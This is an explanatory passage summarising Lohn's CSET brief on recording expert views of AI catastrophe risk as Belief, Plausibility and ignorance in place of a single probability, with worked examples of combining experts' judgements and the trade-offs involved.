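Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, questions whether experts should summarise such a poorly understood risk in one probability. The first example in the brief, published by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, is a die. Someone has seen three of its six sides, one with a star and two blank. Asked for the probability of rolling a star, she might say 1/3, because one of the three sides she has seen has a star. But she has firm evidence of a star on only one of the six sides, which Lohn calls a Belief of 1/6. Only two sides are certainly blank, so as many as four could have stars, and the Plausibility is 4/6. The gap between the two numbers corresponds to the three sides she hasn't seen.

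Lohn suggests recording an expert's view as three numbers that add up to one: certainty that catastrophe will happen, certainty that it won't, and ignorance. The probability is the first number divided by the sum of the first two. The analyst's 10% could then represent very different states of knowledge:

| | Certain it will happen | Certain it won't | Ignorance | Plausibility | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
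| Knows a great deal | 10% | 90% | 0% | 10% | 10% |
| Knows very little | 1% | 9% | 90% | 91% | 10% |

This could help to locate a disagreement. In the Forecasting Research Institute's eight-week project, the sceptics initially put the probability of catastrophe at 0.1% and the worried group put it at 25%. Lohn shows that both groups could have had the same Belief in catastrophe, 0.05%, and differed only in how certain they were that it wouldn't happen (49.95% for the sceptics and 0.15% for the worried group). Nobody asked the groups for these figures, though, and Lohn thinks their arguments suggest that their Beliefs did differ.

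However, readers lose the simple arithmetic of odds. Suppose two independent experts say they are 15% and 20% confident of catastrophe. If the remaining 85% and 80% represent ignorance, their combined Belief is 32% and the Plausibility is 100%. If the remainders instead represent confidence that catastrophe won't happen, one standard method, Dempster's rule, gives 4.2% for both Belief and Plausibility. Another, Yager's rule, treats conflict between the experts as ignorance and gives a Belief of 3% and a Plausibility of 32%. Lohn acknowledges that having to choose between such rules is an important shortcoming and that some cases lead to paradoxes.

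The result also depends on the choice of prior. Multiplying the two experts' odds gives a probability of 4.2%, which is correct only if both experts and the person combining their views started at 50%. If all three started at 10%, each expert has found evidence that catastrophe is more likely, and the combined probability should be 28%.

Decisions can also be harder without a probability. A regulator who would act on any risk above 5% would act on an estimate of 10%, but wouldn't know what to do with a range from 1% to 91%. Lohn says Belief and Plausibility may also be less accurate than probabilities because analysts have had less practice with them.

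Lohn advises continuing to ask experts for a probability, but also asking how strong the evidence is that catastrophe will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't. The analyst can answer both questions from her log. Her overall factor of 16.3 might come entirely from alarming evidence, or from alarming evidence worth a factor of 49 combined with reassuring evidence worth a factor of 1/3. Either way, she moves from a prior of 2% to 25%. In the second case, however, her probability would be 50% if the reassuring evidence turned out to be worthless, and 0.7% if the alarming evidence did.
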